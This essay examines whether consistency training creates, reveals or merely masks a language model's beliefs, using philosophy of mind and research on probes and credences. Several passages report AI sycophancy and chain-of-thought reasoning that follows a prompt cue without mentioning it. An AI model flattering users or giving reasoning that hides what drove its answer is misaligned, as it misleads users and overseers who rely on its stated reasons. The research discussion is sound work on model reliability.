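# Does consistency training create a language model's beliefs or reveal them?

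## What consistency training is and why it raises a question about belief

Consistency training is fine-tuning that rewards a language model for giving related answers to related inputs. If two prompts ask the same thing in different words, the answers should match, and if one prompt negates the other, the answers should flip. Developers usually run it without labels marking which answer is true. Engineers use it to make chatbots more reliable, but it also bears on an older question in the philosophy of mind, which is whether a creature whose answers are inconsistent can have beliefs. Some philosophers hold that it cannot. If they are right, consistency training might give a model beliefs. It might also only bring out beliefs the model already had, or make the model appear to have beliefs when it has none.

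### How a language model comes to contradict itself

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text that *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) estimates at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Whenever a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Over weeks or months, the network forms internal representations, which are patterns of activity that stand for features of the text, and these let it continue passages that were not in the pretraining text. Good prediction does not require a single opinion, because the pretraining text includes both people who call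 a food additive poisonous and people who call it harmless, and a good predictor has to be able to continue both.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses much less material. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are curated dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between candidate answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model receives a reward for answers that the second network scores highly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the usual forms of fine-tuning score each answer on its own, so a model can do well on every prompt and still contradict itself between prompts. In their opening example, a model says yes both to a user who asks it to confirm that the flavour enhancer MSG is safe and to a user who asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful.

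A change of wording alone can lead a model to contradict itself. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how sensitive models are to a user's phrasing, includes the example of a person who wants to bring a small claims case against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The model has to say which area of law the problem falls under. "Is this a courts question?" and "This is a courts question, right?" are paraphrases, so a model that answers yes to the first and no to the second has contradicted itself.

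Negation gives a sharper test, because the correct relation between the answers is known in advance. In Kim and colleagues' example, the model answers yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Moral questions need some care. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, ask whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment, and then whether it should not. A model that says yes to both is incoherent, but one that says no to both may not be, since someone could think the override is permissible but not obligatory.

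The last example involves a biasing prompt, which contains an irrelevant cue, such as a user's suggested answer, that pushes the model towards one reply. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a multiple-choice question about oil spills. On the clean prompt, which had no cue, the model reasoned that spills typically reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supports option A. When the prompt included a cue favouring option B, the model reasoned that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance. Either argument would look plausible on its own, and the second did not mention the cue.

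### What the training does and why developers want it

Chua and colleagues propose bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which directly targets the oil-spill kind of conflict. The researchers ask the model a question without any cue and keep its answer, including the reasoning, without checking whether it is correct. They then add a cue that favours a randomly chosen option and fine-tune the model to give the kept answer to the cued prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model so that its internal activity on the cued prompt matches its activity on the uncued one.

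*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes the idea shared by consistency training methods as encouraging a model to remain stable across clean and perturbed versions of one input, rather than supervising a new target behaviour. This description fits cues and paraphrases, where the input changes in an irrelevant way and the answer should stay the same (an invariance). It fits negation less well, because the answer should then change in a matching way, from yes to no (an equivariance).

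Developers have practical reasons to want consistent models. One is to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Pres and colleagues point to OpenAI's decision in 2025 to roll back GPT-4o after users tired of its flattery. Contradictions also do harm when users aren't looking for agreement, because two people with the same problem can get opposite advice just because they worded it differently. And a model whose reasoning on one prompt carries over to the next is easier to predict and audit. Developers can also use consistency training on questions that have no labeled answers, because a judge can often see that two answers conflict without knowing which is right.

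### The puzzle about belief

Saying that a model should be consistent suggests that it has a view. But consistency is also one of the main signs people use to decide whether a model has a view. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a definition by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a language model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text that fits with it, when asked directly. A model that affirms a claim under some wordings and denies it under others does not believe the claim by this definition. If consistency training then makes the model affirm the claim every time, the model does believe it. The definition applies regardless of where the consistency came from, so by this definition the training has created a belief, although its purpose was to stop irrelevant features of the prompt from distorting a belief the model already had.

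The result is less automatic on other accounts of belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) notes that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all, but argues that coherence alone is too weak to pick out belief-like states inside a network. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that even a real internal representation need not be a belief, because beliefs are judged by whether they are true. The puzzle therefore looks different to interpretationists and representationalists. Interpretationists think a system has the beliefs that best explain its behaviour on the assumption that it is largely rational, while representationalists think a belief is an internal state with a certain content and a certain role in thought and action.

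The idea that consistency training reveals beliefs and the idea that it creates them both appear in the literature, sometimes in one paper. Pres and colleagues write that their approach does not teach models new behaviours and only constrains behaviours that "models can already produce". Elsewhere they suggest that strong consistency pressure over many contexts might push a network towards a stable representation of itself, since one compact representation is more efficient than many separate input-output rules. Their worry there is about a model's picture of itself, but the reasoning seems to apply to its opinions on nutrition too. One stored state that determines the answer to every question about MSG is more efficient than a separate habit for each phrasing, and if that state was not there before, the training has created it.

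Developers cannot answer this question just from knowing how they trained the model. *Who Put the I in AI?* notes that nobody checks a model's internal states during this phase of training. ACT is a partial exception because it compares activity inside the network, but it only makes two patterns of activity match and does not establish what either represents.

### One question in ten wordings

Suppose a developer asks a model, in ten different wordings, whether MSG is safe to eat in normal amounts. The model answers yes to six and no to four. After consistency training it answers yes to all ten.

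*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes two standard ways to score this change. One is the share of answers in the largest agreeing group, which rises from 60% to 100%. The other is the share of pairs of answers that agree. Ten answers make 45 pairs. Before training, 21 of them agreed (15 pairs of yeses and 6 pairs of noes), or 47%, and afterwards all 45 agree. Both scores would also be perfect if training had made every answer no, or if the model had started ignoring the question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that training on consistency alone could make a model collapse into giving the same answer, such as yes, to everything. If the model still answers other questions sensibly, at least four explanations fit the ten yeses.

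On the first explanation, the revealing hypothesis, the model believed all along that MSG is safe. Its weights stored this information, which reached its answer under six wordings of the question but not under the other four. Those four may have changed the answer because they contained the word "chemical", or because the model has a general leaning towards "no" of the kind that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports. The training repaired the readout, the step that turns information represented inside the model into its answer. This hypothesis needs a network that can represent one thing and output another, and there is some sign of this in models without consistency training. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work that traced sycophantic answers to a late-layer override of an internal representation that was already correct.

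Under the installing hypothesis, the model had no opinion about MSG before consistency training. Each of the ten wordings triggered a more or less separate habit, and six of those habits happened to produce a yes. This is less surprising given evidence, cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), that models by default group prompts internally more by shared vocabulary than by shared meaning. Training would then have built a common state behind the ten answers. Other kinds of fine-tuning may be able to do this. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports effects that spread to tasks unlike the training material, though its method taught the reactions that go with a chosen belief and did not merely reward agreement between answers.

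According to the masking hypothesis, by contrast, the tendencies behind the four noes survive in the weights, and the training has only suppressed them in conditions like those of the training data. They return if the conditions change enough. Research on consistency training itself gives this hypothesis some support. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that resistance to a cue usually weakened when they moved the cue to a new place in the prompt.

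Under the imitating hypothesis, the model gives its new yeses because it has learned that prompts that look a certain way call for a yes, much as a student might memorise the answer key without reading the textbook. It has learned nothing about MSG. It still represents as true whatever it did before training, if anything, but its trained answers do not depend on that. Under the revealing hypothesis, training also leaves the model's representation of the facts unchanged, but the answer comes from that representation.

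### What would tell the four apart

The ten answers cannot separate these stories, since all four were built to fit them. Three other kinds of evidence might.

One test of whether a model believes an answer is how it uses that answer in situations it wasn't trained on. For example, a model that believes MSG is safe should also say that a cook need not leave it out of a family recipe and that a restaurant need not print a warning on its menu. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the practical test is whether attributing a belief to a model lets an observer predict what it will do in new circumstances.

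Another test is whether the answer holds under a new kind of pressure, such as a user who claims to be a doctor or a long conversation full of complaints. The pressure has to come without evidence, because someone who believes that MSG is safe should reconsider when shown a good study. An answer that no evidence could change is not a sign of belief either.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from inside the network. When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which vary with the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to tell true statements from false ones. They record the activations $h$ at some layer for statements whose truth they know, then fit coefficients $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the true statements and negative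 for the false ones. They can then apply the probe to a new statement, such as "MSG is safe to eat". A probe can go wrong by detecting something that is only correlated with truth, such as how often people assert a claim. It also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

| Hypothesis | Untrained consequences of the yes | Truth probe before and after training | New kinds of pressure |
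|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Recipes and advice tended to treat MSG as safe before training, and do so more regularly afterwards | Reads "true" beforehand, even on the four wordings that drew a no; little change afterwards | The yes mostly holds; where it gives way, the probe still reads "true" |
| Installing | Advice begins to treat MSG as safe only after training, including in tasks unlike the training data | No steady reading beforehand; "true" across wordings afterwards | The yes holds about as well as the model's other settled answers |
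| Masking | Advice changes close to the trained prompts; warnings about MSG come back elsewhere | Readings conflict across wordings beforehand, and the conflict survives training, perhaps more faintly on the trained wordings | The no returns |
| Imitating | Advice stays as it was | The same reading before and after, whatever it was | The yes lasts as long as the prompt resembles the training data, and may persist where it should change, as under negation |

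Researchers need measurements from before training to tell a revealed belief from an installed one, because the two look the same on every measure after successful training. To tell whether training revealed a belief or taught the model to imitate one, they have to alter the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's answer changes, since an unchanged probe reading is consistent with both.

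More than one of these hypotheses can be true at once. Training might build a new state that handles most prompts while the old habit survives beside it, which would be both installing and masking. The answer may also differ between propositions. Pretraining text almost always gives Paris as the capital of France, so if consistency training makes a model's inconsistent answers about it consistent, the natural guess is that training revealed an existing belief. On an obscure point, or one on which the text is evenly divided, there may have been no belief to reveal. A single training run can cover thousands of questions of both kinds, so an average over all of them could show a modest change in the probe results that isn't typical of any question.

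## What theories of belief say about coherence produced by training

In the MSG example, a model answered yes to six wordings of a question and no to four before consistency training, and yes to all ten afterward. Someone could argue that the training gave the model a belief.

1. A system believes something about a matter only if its responses on that matter are coherent enough.
2. Before training, the model's responses about MSG were not coherent enough.
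3. After training, they are.
4. So the training brought a belief about MSG into being.

The argument's first premise, that belief requires coherence, is enough to show that an incoherent model had no belief before training. To conclude that the model has one afterwards, we must also assume that coherence was the only thing missing. Many philosophers who accept the first premise would reject that assumption.

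### Why coherence might be a condition of belief

The idea that belief requires coherence owes most to Donald Davidson. In *Mental Events*, he argues that a belief leads to behaviour only in combination with other beliefs, desires and attitudes. For example, a man who says "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars shows that he believes it only if he understands English, meant to answer, and heard the sounds as a question. Trying to define the belief without mental vocabulary fails because each repair to the definition brings in another mental condition. Davidson concludes that an interpreter cannot attribute beliefs one at a time and has to attribute a whole set that makes sense together.

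On Henry Jackman's reconstruction, Davidson's premise is that a "constitutive ideal of rationality" constrains the use of mental terms but not of physical ones. A geologist can still call a rock with very odd properties a rock, but an interpreter who finds no coherence at all in a creature's supposed beliefs no longer has a reason to call them beliefs. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces this to a thought experiment about an interpreter who starts out knowing neither a speaker's language nor the speaker's mind. The interpreter can work out what the words mean only by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and fit together, an assumption called the principle of charity.

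David Lewis held a different version of the principle. As Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Lewis thought an interpreter should also attribute the errors that the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training. A language model's evidence is text in which some people call MSG poisonous, so Lewis's interpreter would not be surprised to find a model that was wrong or in doubt about MSG.

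Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that a believer is any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by a strategy that people use on each other all the time. They treat someone as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires that agent ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. Coherence comes in because the predictor begins by assuming perfect rationality, with no contradictory beliefs and no missed implications, and then assumes less where the behaviour requires it.

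Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) sets out an exact version of the idea from decision theory. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, as a number between 0 and 1. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, exactly one assignment of credences, paired with a scale of how much the agent values each outcome, represents the agent as maximising expected value. One axiom, transitivity, requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Behaviourists about credence think that having credences is just being representable in this way. On their view, an agent that breaks the axioms has no credences, so training it to obey them would give it some.

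The creation argument is strongest if a model's credences merely summarize its choices, but researchers probably do not mean this when they discuss a model's confidence. Keeling and Street point out that researchers cite credences to explain how a model processes a question, which a summary of its choices could not do. They also note that researchers usually offer a reported confidence or a count of answers as evidence, not a pattern of choices.

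Outside decision theory, Davidson, Lewis and Dennett require coherence of a creature's attitudes taken as a whole, but the creation argument needs coherence among a model's answers on one topic. A model could be coherent enough overall to count as a believer while giving contradictory answers about MSG.

### Coherence as a standard that believers can fail

In *Are language models rational?*, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as something believers ought to have. They distinguish something arational, like a toaster, to which standards of rationality do not apply, from someone irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, who fails to meet those standards. If the contradictory model is like the person, it had beliefs about MSG before consistency training, and the training made it more rational.

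For Hofweber and colleagues, whether a language model ought to be coherent, as a person should be and a toaster need not, depends on whether truth is the standard by which its internal states count as correct. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the states of a merely pretrained model are more like the imagining, because they serve to predict text and a false representation can do that well. Since the text contradicts itself, a demand for coherence would even work against what the model learned to do. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard, and the demand for coherence then follows, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

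Hofweber and colleagues also offer a definition of a model's credence that does not presuppose coherence. Ask the model whether a claim $p$ is the case. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability it gives to replies that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and $ds(p)$ the total probability it gives to replies that dissent. Then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model is asked whether MSG is safe and gives 45% of its probability to assent, 30% to dissent and the rest to evasions. Its credence that MSG is safe is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. The definition doesn't require its credence that MSG is not safe to be 0.4. If that is also 0.6, the credences are incoherent, but the model still has them. Hofweber and colleagues say explicitly that giving matching answers to a claim and its negation is a norm of rationality, not part of what credence is.

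One argument that a truth-seeking model ought to be coherent relies on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. The theorem measures accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. For example, a model with a credence of 0.6 in both "MSG is safe" and "MSG is not safe" scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever is true, while a model with 0.5 in both scores 0.50.

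The guaranteed improvement on 0.6 and 0.6 comes from hedging. A model that moves to complete confidence in "MSG is safe" scores 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, so the theorem doesn't support training that makes a wavering model firmly affirm one side.

Davidson would probably not accept this definition of credence. It replaces the man's "Yes" to the question about Mars with a probability of saying "Yes", and the same further conditions apply. The disagreement is over how much else has to be in place before an assent expresses a belief. The answer determines whether the untrained model had inconsistent beliefs or no belief on the matter.

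### Was the model too incoherent before training?

Even philosophers who think belief requires coherence can allow that the model had a belief about MSG before training. Dennett expects people to have some false beliefs, but thinks each one depends on a background of true ones. A man's false belief that there is a snake on a bar stool depends on his true beliefs that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett guesses that more than nine in ten of a person's beliefs are truths that experience made available and relevant. If a model answers sensibly about salt, allergies and cooking, an interpreter can treat four bad answers about MSG as lapses.

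Some lapses are still hard to interpret. Dennett describes a man who called a biologist from a bar to settle a bet on whether rabbits are birds. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett asks whether the man could really have believed this, and says only that it would take a bit of a story to accept it.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give a more precise test of when, for an interpretationist, attributing beliefs explains a system's behaviour well. Roughly, the attribution has to be sufficiently simpler than rival explanations and predict accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Saying that an apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground is about as simple as citing gravity but predicts much less. Cell biology could in principle explain why someone bought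 a coffee, but saying that they wanted one is a far simpler explanation.

Lederman and Mahowald then apply the test to models. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe that person under an invented name, it described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre. The simplest way to predict how the model would answer more questions about Marion Starlight is to suppose that it intends the name to stand for him. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs. They say that much more work would be needed to establish how reliably models use new names this way. The example is not direct evidence about topics on which a model contradicts itself.

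When a model's answers about a topic are inconsistent before training, an interpretationist should check whether the errors have a pattern. Suppose the belief that MSG is safe predicts six of a model's ten answers about MSG. Adding that the model tends to say no when a question contains the word "chemical" may predict all ten. If the same tendency explains the model's odd answers about baking soda and table salt, the interpreter already needed it, so it adds little complexity, and the best explanation is that the model believed MSG was safe before training. If each of the four noes needs a separate explanation, the full account is hardly simpler than a list of the answers, and an interpretationist should say that the model had no belief about the matter.

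Another hypothesis, in Lewis's spirit, is that the model had weighed the conflicting text it learned from and was about 60% confident that MSG is safe. This fits well if the model gives a mixture of yeses and noes to every wording of the question when asked repeatedly. It fits badly if the same four wordings always produce a no, because doubt about MSG doesn't normally depend on how the question is worded. If the hypothesis is right, consistency training replaced moderate confidence with high confidence without giving the model new evidence, and neither created nor revealed a belief.

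### Whether matching answers are enough

After training, the ten answers match. Davidson's Mars example suggests that this agreement is a small part of what belief involves. Dennett's word "voluminously" suggests the same, since ten correct predictions about versions of one question are not many.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* explains why breadth matters. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only those behaviours. The explanation that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it food does cover them, so it is worth having. A thermostat's behaviour has one simple mechanical explanation, and attributing beliefs to it adds nothing.

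If training has taught a model the rule "say yes when a question mentions MSG and asks about safety", we can explain its answers to those questions by that rule, without attributing a belief to it. It is harder to find such a rule if the model also suggests MSG for a bland soup, doubts a customer's theory that MSG caused a headache, and corrects a leaflet that calls it a poison. The wording of these replies has little in common, but each would make sense from someone who thought MSG was safe, so the belief explains something that the rule does not.

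A mechanism with no bearing on belief can also produce consistent answers, as Keeling and Street show with temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities for its next token. The user chooses it when generating text. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% at a temperature of 1 will give "yes" about 98% at a temperature of 0.1, because the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power. Someone who asked the question a hundred times would think the model was unusually confident, although its weights had not changed. Lowering the temperature would not remove conflicts between phrasings, however. If "no" had 60% under another phrasing, it would now have 98% there. Consistency training changes the weights and can remove that kind of conflict. But anyone comparing a model before and after training has to keep the temperature fixed, or part of the new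 coherence may come from the setting.

### Whether the origin of the coherence matters

A model may hold a belief even if developers made its answers consistent by adjusting its weights. People get much of their coherence in comparable ways. A child who calls whales fish on Monday and mammals on Tuesday will call them mammals every day once a teacher has corrected her often enough. The teacher's corrections are no reason to deny that the child believes whales are mammals. We would have reason to doubt it if she could recite the sentence but still expected whales to have gills.

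Hofweber and colleagues regard fine-tuning and direct editing as outside changes to a model, and so not as rational responses to evidence. Still, they argue that the norms of coherence apply to the resulting state however it came about. Herrmann and Levinstein are also reluctant to deny that a model has beliefs just because those beliefs changed while its weights were changing.

Hofweber and colleagues think training history matters in one respect, because it determines whether a model's states have truth as their standard. They contrast training on text that developers chose because it was true with training on text that merely happens to be true. Only the first gives the model's states the function of being true. Consistency training selects for agreement, not truth. On their account, applying it directly to a pretrained model would therefore make the model's states more coherent without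 making them beliefs. If a developer applied it to a chatbot that earlier fine-tuning had rewarded for truthfulness, the states it acted on could already be beliefs. In both cases, consistency training does not itself turn representations into beliefs. It is uncertain how much truthfulness the earlier fine-tuning supplies. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they take to be true, which might not be closely enough connected to what is true.

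Interpretationists face a more awkward consequence of ignoring how a pattern of behaviour originated. If only the pattern matters, a model that imitates having a belief well enough has that belief. The claim that it is merely imitating is then meaningful only if the imitation is imperfect.

The philosopher Ned Block devised the best-known objection to views of this kind. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Up to that length, it converses as intelligently as a person, but it only looks things up. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, and therefore that how a system produces its behaviour matters as well as the behaviour itself. By the same reasoning, a model with a stored "yes" for every question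 about MSG would give the same answers as a believer without having the belief.

Interpretationists can accept that the imagined machine has beliefs, odd as that sounds, or they can reply that nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. If only one in a billion made sense, there would still be more sensible prompts than atoms in the observable universe. A network with billions or trillions of weights can't store a separate reply to each, so if it answers sensibly across that whole range, it must be using a method that takes less storage than looking up replies.

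The reply supports attributing beliefs only where behaviour is broad, because a large network could easily store a table of answers to a few thousand questions in ten wordings each. Block's objection is therefore strongest against the narrow coherence that a consistency training set can directly produce, and interpretationists already had reason to hesitate to attribute beliefs on that basis.

### If a belief is a stored state

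Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state and that coherent answers are only a sign of it, so they reject the premise that belief requires coherent answers. A believer may answer incoherently because something interferes between the state and the answer, and a clever mimic may answer coherently without having the state. Consistency training might therefore have changed only how a model's internal states produce its answers.

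Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation inside a model, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They look for a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and uses that mark to compute its output. Their reason for looking inside the model is practical, and they don't claim that every theory of belief requires an internal representation. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and might not care about them. Researchers can, however, record and alter every activation in a model.

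**Accuracy.** What researchers decode from the representation should be mostly correct on questions the model had every chance to learn about. Otherwise, true beliefs could not help explain the model's success. Researchers can apply this criterion only to settled questions, and Herrmann and Levinstein exclude, for example, whether most people benefit from multivitamins. A probe can also be accurate without detecting truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on statements without negations. When they added negated statements, the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had been detecting something that correlated with truth in the original data.

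Coherence requires that the decoded value stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and that it reverse when the sentence is negated. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". Researchers can check coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it has to be one of them, so the two claims should get opposite values.

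**Uniformity** requires that the same way of decoding work across subjects such as cities, numbers and plants. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a pragmatic requirement, since a model that tracked truth differently in each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth that researchers could use. They cite evidence from Marks and Tegmark that the pattern for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

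The model should use the representation when it produces its output. Suppose someone wants to stay dry and asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model starts to recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence is necessary because without it no one could say what the model believes. If a model's representation marked "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false, there would be no more reason to treat one value as its opinion than the other. They think coherence is not sufficient because a representation of something else, such as what most Westerners believe, can also be coherent.

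The argument that consistency training creates beliefs relies on coherent answers, but Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion requires a coherent internal representation. Training that rewards matching answers could leave the model's representation of truth unchanged. Activation consistency training works on activations directly, but what it makes coherent may not be a representation of truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use complicates the idea that training merely reveals a belief. Suppose the model already represented MSG as safe, and training only connected that representation to the four wordings it used to answer with "no". The representation has not changed, but the model now uses it more widely, so by this criterion it has become more belief-like. If it already guided the model's recipes and advice, the change is small. If it guided almost nothing, a representationalist who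 cares about a state's role in thought and action should say that training created the belief, even though the information was there from the start.

### Measuring confidence and producing a number

The same problem arises for degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street discuss three of the techniques researchers already use to measure them: asking the model to state its confidence, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading off the probability it gives to "yes" or "true".

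A developer might want a model to state probabilities only because they are useful. If they are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the claims given 80% are true, they help users decide how far to trust the model, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to confidence. Keeling and Street distinguish eliciting a useful number from measuring a credence. Researchers who want models to be honest need to measure credences, because a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person.

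Keeling and Street are sceptical of formulas that turn a model's output probabilities into credences, including one with the same form as Hofweber and colleagues'. The formula they criticise counts only assent and dissent, so it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. It also gives different numbers for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and choosing either wording as the true measure would be arbitrary.

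Consistency training can remove the need to choose between wordings by making a model give the same probability under each one. This agreement could come about in two ways, and the numbers would look the same in both. Training may have let a single underlying confidence determine the number under every wording, which would make the number a better measurement of that confidence. Or it may have adjusted the numbers one by one until they agreed, without tying them to any underlying confidence.

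Hofweber and colleagues would see less of a problem here. Their definition is meant to capture "revealed belief", and they accept that it would fail for a model that could lie by saying the opposite of what it believes. If a credence is a ratio of assent to dissent, then training that changes the ratio changes the credence, and there is no further fact about whether the ratio measures a credence. Keeling and Street think there is a further fact if models have credences at all, which they consider plausible but not established. They do not think decoding truth from a model's activations would settle whether it has credences, since the activations might encode something like desires that happen to correlate with the truth.

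### When there was nothing definite to reveal

All the verdicts so far assume that before training the model either did or did not believe that MSG was safe. Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory of belief does not make that assumption. On his view, believing something means fitting a certain profile of dispositions closely enough. Someone who believes that flying is safe is disposed to say so, to board planes without fuss, to be surprised by news of a crash and to draw the obvious conclusions. A man who quotes the accident statistics to his friends but drives nine hours to avoid a flight fits only part of the profile. He is an in-between case, and once someone has described everything he is disposed to do, say and feel, there is no further fact about whether he really believes that flying is safe.

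The model that answered yes to six wordings could also be an in-between case. Consistency training would then move it along a scale, by an amount that depends on which dispositions changed. A model that answers yes to ten wordings but still leaves MSG out of its recipes is like the man with the statistics, and its belief is still partial. A dispositionalist might also wonder whether any language model could fit the whole profile, since for people it includes feelings such as surprise, which models may not have.

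This allows for the possibility that it was indeterminate what the model believed until training settled the matter. Dennett gives a similar example, although he uses it for a different purpose. A customer asks for some baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. The customer had no desire for any particular number, so if he says "two hundred", he isn't reporting a desire he already had. His answer isn't arbitrary either, since he would never have said two or two million. Dennett thinks language constantly forces people to express vague convictions in precise terms. A yes-or-no question about MSG may do this to a language model, and consistency training may then make its answer stable.

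On this account, training does not reveal a belief, because there was no definite belief to reveal. It does not quite create one either, because the model was already disposed to say and do many of the things a believer would. Even full knowledge of the untrained network would not show which answer was the model's real one, so the indeterminacy does not come from researchers' ignorance. The account also implies that the four noes were not lies or slips, because the model had no definite opinion about MSG to misreport.

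The settling account fits best where the model's dispositions were close to evenly balanced. If a model had answered yes to all ten wordings and recommended MSG in its recipes, training it to answer no would have replaced a belief rather than settled one. Researchers could check for balance by training copies of the model towards yes and towards no. If both answers took similarly little training and spread about equally well to recipes and advice, nothing in the original model strongly favoured either. If no took much more training than yes, or kept slipping back, the original model was already disposed towards yes. That disposition might be a faint belief or just a habit of agreeing, and the comparison would not show which.

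A representationalist could object that the model's internal state must have had some content before training, whatever answers the model gave. But a partly formed representation could also fail to settle what the model believed. For example, activations might mark MSG as safe in questions about cooking and as harmful in questions about additives, and nothing inside the network would give a reason to prefer either one as the model's belief.

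If a model had no settled opinion before training, the developer's sample of questions may have decided which one it ended up with. One natural method is to collect the model's answers to several wordings of a question and train it towards the majority answer. In the example, most of the answers to the ten wordings were yes. Ten other wordings, perhaps with more mentions of chemicals, might have produced six noes, and the same method would then have trained the model to say that MSG is unsafe.

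## What the training objectives reward and what they leave undetermined

Training a model towards the majority answer is one of many ways to make its answers agree. Each method has an objective, a formula that scores the model's behaviour, and training adjusts the weights to improve the score. The objective determines which changes training rewards, but it determines less about what the model believes, because models with quite different opinions can get the same score.

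### The consistency function

The most general formula comes from Pres and colleagues, who define a consistency function $\phi$ that scores several inputs and outputs together. For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2) = \mathbf{1}[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)] - 1$$

Here $R$ is a relation between the inputs, such as one being a paraphrase of the other, and $S$ is the relation the answers should then have. The bracket equals 1 if the conditional inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. Developers can add the average of $\phi$, multiplied by a weight, to an ordinary training objective.

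Invariance and equivariance are two families of consistency rules. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to $x$, and let $g$ be a change to the input. Invariance requires that $f(g(x)) = f(x)$. Equivariance requires that $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$, where $g'$ is the matching change to the answer. For example, if $g$ negates a yes-or-no question, $g'$ swaps yes and no.

Choosing $R$ and $S$ takes judgement. In one of Pres and colleagues' examples, $R$ holds when two statements contradict each other, and $S$ holds when the two answers contradict each other. "MSG is safe for everyone" and "MSG is harmful to everyone" cannot both be true, but if MSG harms only a few people, both are false. A rule that required one yes and one no would then train the model to answer one of them wrongly, so the rule is safe only for a claim and its exact negation.

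The same example shows that the rule applies equally to falsehoods. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that has just learned that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and say it should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Meiji was not the last emperor, but consistency training would still reward the model for drawing out the claim's implications.

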